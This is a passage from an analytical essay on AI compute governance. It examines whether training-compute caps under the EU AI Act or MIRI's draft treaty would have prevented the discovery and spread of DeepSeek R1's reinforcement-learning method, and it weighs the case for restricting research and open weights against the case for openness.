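The transformer's advantage was already nearly eightfold in models so small that almost anyone could train them. A small laboratory could therefore have seen that transformers were better, but not how much better they would become. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is probably similar, since TinyZero showed a clear effect for $30. But TinyZero failed with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, so a slightly smaller test could easily have missed the effect.

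Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues in a model of how AI systems might speed up AI research, in which computing for experiments is one of the inputs to better algorithms. If researchers and experiments are close substitutes, many clever people with few chips can still make discoveries. If they are strong complements, extra researchers add little once every chip is busy. A laboratory that has enough chips for 20 trials a year gets 20 results, however many researchers it employs. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a possible bottleneck rather than an established one. They also observe that algorithms have so far improved as computing budgets have grown, which makes the two hard to separate.

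It is hard to tell from the history of reasoning models whether computing or researchers mattered more to the discovery, because the companies that made it had more of both, and OpenAI's team had spent years on the problem. A small group could probably have found a modest version of the effect in the spring of 2024, and a striking one if it had moved quickly in August. Showing that the same training could produce something like o1 would have been much harder. The group would have needed a large base model, software that could train it, and someone willing to spend perhaps $100,000 or more on an idea that had looked only moderately promising in small tests. Some large base models were free by then, possibly including the 230-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek used in its own trials.

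## What the replications imply for limits on training compute

Governments that want to slow or supervise AI development often focus on training compute, because the largest runs need thousands of specialised chips that are expensive and hard to hide. A cap would directly limit how large a model anyone could train, but its effect on new methods is less clear. It is uncertain whether anyone would have discovered how to train a model like R1-Zero if a cap had been in force in 2024, and whether small groups would still have picked up the method within weeks.

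### Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) collects data on how much computing it takes to develop a new method. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The paper lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors.

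For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of all the models trained for it, including comparison runs, and the combined peak speed of the researchers' chips. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took an estimated 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training data structures among many chips, took almost no FLOP to test because it leaves the mathematics of training unchanged, but its developers used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of FLOP. Among the others, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper.

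Barnett then found that a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have excluded only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips are unlikely to do so in rival countries. But if the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that uses a significant amount of compute will take 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cap at that level might then slow progress.

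Barnett's table suggests that both caps would have had more effect on recent work than the overall figure of half implies. All eight innovations from 2024 used more FLOP than GPT-2's training. He found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and for only two of the twelve that used more than 10²² FLOP. Eight H100s running at half their peak speed would need almost ten months for experiments totalling 10²³ FLOP.

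Researchers may have used more compute than they needed. Barnett points out that under a cap on compute, they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner.

A simple count also treats all innovations as equally valuable. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains in their extrapolation, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the transformer and the Chinchilla rule for dividing training compute between model size and data. The transformer paper's experiments would have fit easily under the GPT-2 cap, but the Chinchilla paper's experiments used 10²³ FLOP and would have exceeded it. Cunningham and colleagues add that when compute is scarce, researchers have no incentive to look for algorithms that help only at large scale, and couldn't confirm that such algorithms work.

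### Adding R1 to the catalogue

Two of the limits Barnett acknowledges in his study are especially important for R1. He counted only the experiments in published papers, so failed attempts and early trials are missing. This omission could be large, since research and development takes up most of AI companies' spending on compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). He also left out everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning for reasoning. He thinks innovations at that stage may have needed less compute, but says this could change as companies spend more on it.

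DeepSeek's 147,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and R1 come to between 5 × 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP, depending on utilisation. By Barnett's method, R1 would exceed the GPT-2 cap even without counting DeepSeek's other experiments. R1's 512 chips had a slightly higher combined speed than the hardware used for any innovation in his catalogue.

TinyZero used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than the transformer paper did. The compute needed to discover the method looks small or large depending on whether TinyZero or DeepSeek's larger run counts as the discovery. A compute cap between the two would have allowed TinyZero's demonstration in a number game but not DeepSeek's run, which showed why the method mattered.

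The effect of a cap also depends on what it counts. Barnett considers a budget for all the compute a developer uses in a given period, such as 10²¹ FLOP a month. R1-Zero's run alone would have used between four months and six years of that budget, and every failed experiment would have counted too. Most rules and proposals instead limit the size of a single run, so a laboratory can make as many smaller attempts as it can afford, including failed ones.

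### Which steps a threshold would have stopped

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to decide which models need closer supervision, but does not ban large runs. Under *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which gives its developer extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold as algorithms improve. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which a language model normally counts as general-purpose and its developer has some basic duties.

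In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, including Barnett, propose a draft treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs, which further train an already pretrained model, above 10²³ FLOP. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need approval from inspectors and could use only approved methods. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

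The main steps in R1's development and replication compare with these limits as follows:

| Step | FLOP | EU AI Act | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose model, below the 10²⁵ threshold | Banned |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 4 × 10²¹ to 7 × 10²² | No new threshold crossed | Allowed, but probably needs approval |
| Training R1's 32-billion-parameter student | About 2 × 10²¹ | No new threshold crossed | Allowed |
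| DeepScaleR | 4 × 10¹⁹ to 9 × 10²⁰ | No new threshold crossed | Allowed |
| TinyZero | 5 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ | No new threshold crossed | Allowed |

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a group that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used at most 3% of the compute used to train its base model, and for TinyZero the share was less than 0.01%.

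The MIRI draft would have banned the pretraining that made R1-Zero possible, but not R1-Zero's own reinforcement learning run. Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B took up to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also above the draft's limit of 10²⁴, while pretraining the 7-billion-parameter version took less than the limit. If the ban had applied from the start, it would have allowed the small models on which DeepSeek got disappointing results and blocked the larger ones on which DeepSeek saw substantial gains. A developer could still have trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 5 trillion tokens instead of 18 trillion, but nobody knows whether that model would have been good enough.

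A ban introduced in January 2025 would have come too late to stop the pretraining. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were above the limit, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent people from using those with public weights. Their separate limit on post-training is meant to stop large modifications to such models, but R1-Zero's training run would have been below it.

DeepSeek would probably have needed the inspectors' approval, since the run exceeded 10²² FLOP if the chips averaged more than about 3% of their peak speed. The inspectors' decision would then have depended on whether GRPO was on the approved list. It might have been, since it was already public.

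DeepSeek could hardly have avoided inspection by using a small cluster, because the weights of DeepSeek-V3 alone take up about 1,340 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. TinyZero used only two GPUs, which would not have needed monitoring.

The post-training limit would more strongly affect the much larger reinforcement learning runs that followed. A run with 100 times R1-Zero's compute would exceed the limit even at the lowest utilisation assumed here.

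### How the method spread

Once DeepSeek had the method, other groups picked it up through four channels:

- *Publication.* DeepSeek's report told researchers which experiment to try. Withholding it might not have delayed them for long, since Moonshot published a similar method at almost the same time.
- *Open weights.* All the cheap projects started from a model that they could download. This was the hardest channel to replace, because small groups could not afford to pretrain their own.
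- *Open software.* Packages such as veRL saved small teams months of engineering. For a very small run this mattered less, as Simple-GRPO showed with a core of 300 lines.
- *A stronger model's outputs.* Hiding the chain of thought did not close this channel, since the Shanghai group still learned from o1-mini. Imitators need only be able to use the stronger model.

A cap on training compute restricts these replications only indirectly, by limiting how good the next free base model or teacher model can be.

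Rules for counting compute can let a student model gain much of its teacher's ability while its official compute stays tiny. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers need not count the compute used to train the teacher in distillation or the compute used to generate publicly accessible training data. They also need not count exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it. These exclusions make the rule workable, since a developer may be unable to tell which public text came from a model.

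### The case for restricting publication and open weights

Scher and colleagues argue that a compute cap can't last unless governments also restrict research. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 10²² in just over four years, which 16 unmonitored H100s could supply in about a week. Progress can also come in sudden jumps that give governments little warning.

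Their draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better chips and on training across computers in different locations. Officials would classify such research as controlled (allowed under supervision) or prohibited. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain free. The closest precedent they give is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default.

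In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett adds that governments can tighten a rule on chips later, but it is almost impossible to withdraw an algorithm that is widely known or a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Even when a model is kept private, other countries can't verify that its developer has deleted every copy. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to 60-fold a year. At the fastest rate, the hundredfold saving would take little more than a year. He thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, but for now he recommends diplomacy, chip tracking and monitoring of AI capabilities.

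Barnett includes among dangerous models those that someone else could modify into dangerous ones. R1-Zero supports this part of his argument, because reinforcement learning greatly improved its base model with a small fraction of the compute used in pretraining. A regulator who had tested only the base model before its release would have badly underestimated what others could make of it. (Barnett would still let people run existing models, which he does not consider dangerous in this sense.)

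Restrictions on research would be difficult to enforce. Scher and colleagues call them "controversial and normally a bad idea", though they think they are necessary here. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to track many of them through interviews. They concede that a project with a few researchers and ordinary hardware might escape notice. Many of the people who repeated DeepSeek's experiment worked outside those companies and needed only a few chips. A publication ban would have to stop a paper before its release, because policing everyone who read it would be hopeless.

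### The case for openness

EU law favours open release for most models. The AI Act says open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and it exempts their developers from some documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. The European Commission cautions that publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal much about its training data, and the release of R1's weights revealed little about R1's.

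The replications also show the benefit of letting outsiders check a company's claims. The retests by Hochlehnert's group, the correction of GRPO by Liu's and the random-reward experiments by Shao's all depended on published models, formulas or code. OpenAI published neither o1's weights nor its method, so outsiders still can't run comparable checks on it.

A ban on research that improves training would be hard to write without also restricting this kind of scrutiny. The correction to GRPO, for example, also saved compute. Anyone who understood the criticism could make the correction, so officials could not allow the criticism to be published and still keep the improvement secret. The draft's category of controlled research could allow supervised checks, but these would depend on officials letting groups like Liu's take part, which had no formal role in checking DeepSeek's work.

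The benefits of openness are well documented for models like R1, and the harm from the small replications looks slight, since most improved only at mathematics or puzzles. The argument for restriction is about future models, where releasing even one could be a permanent mistake. Much therefore depends on whether governments could tell in time that a model had become too dangerous to release. Barnett doubts that they could, because nobody can yet reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, or say which abilities would mark a point of no return.

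### How much one case can show

R1 disproves the claim that limiting the size of training runs will always keep a new method from spreading, but it can't show how often such limits would fail. The method is well known because DeepSeek published it, and methods that companies have kept secret are missing from the record. A study of famous replications will therefore make methods seem to spread more easily than they do.

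R1's method was also unusually easy to copy, since even a small model showed a version of the effect. A cap might cause a much longer delay for a method whose benefits appear only in very large runs. DeepSeek had hundreds of chips and had already paid for its base model, so its success is weak evidence of what its researchers would have achieved under a strict compute budget.

More cases would help, and Barnett suggests extending his catalogue to post-training, including R1 and Tülu 3, and interviewing researchers about how much compute their failed experiments used.
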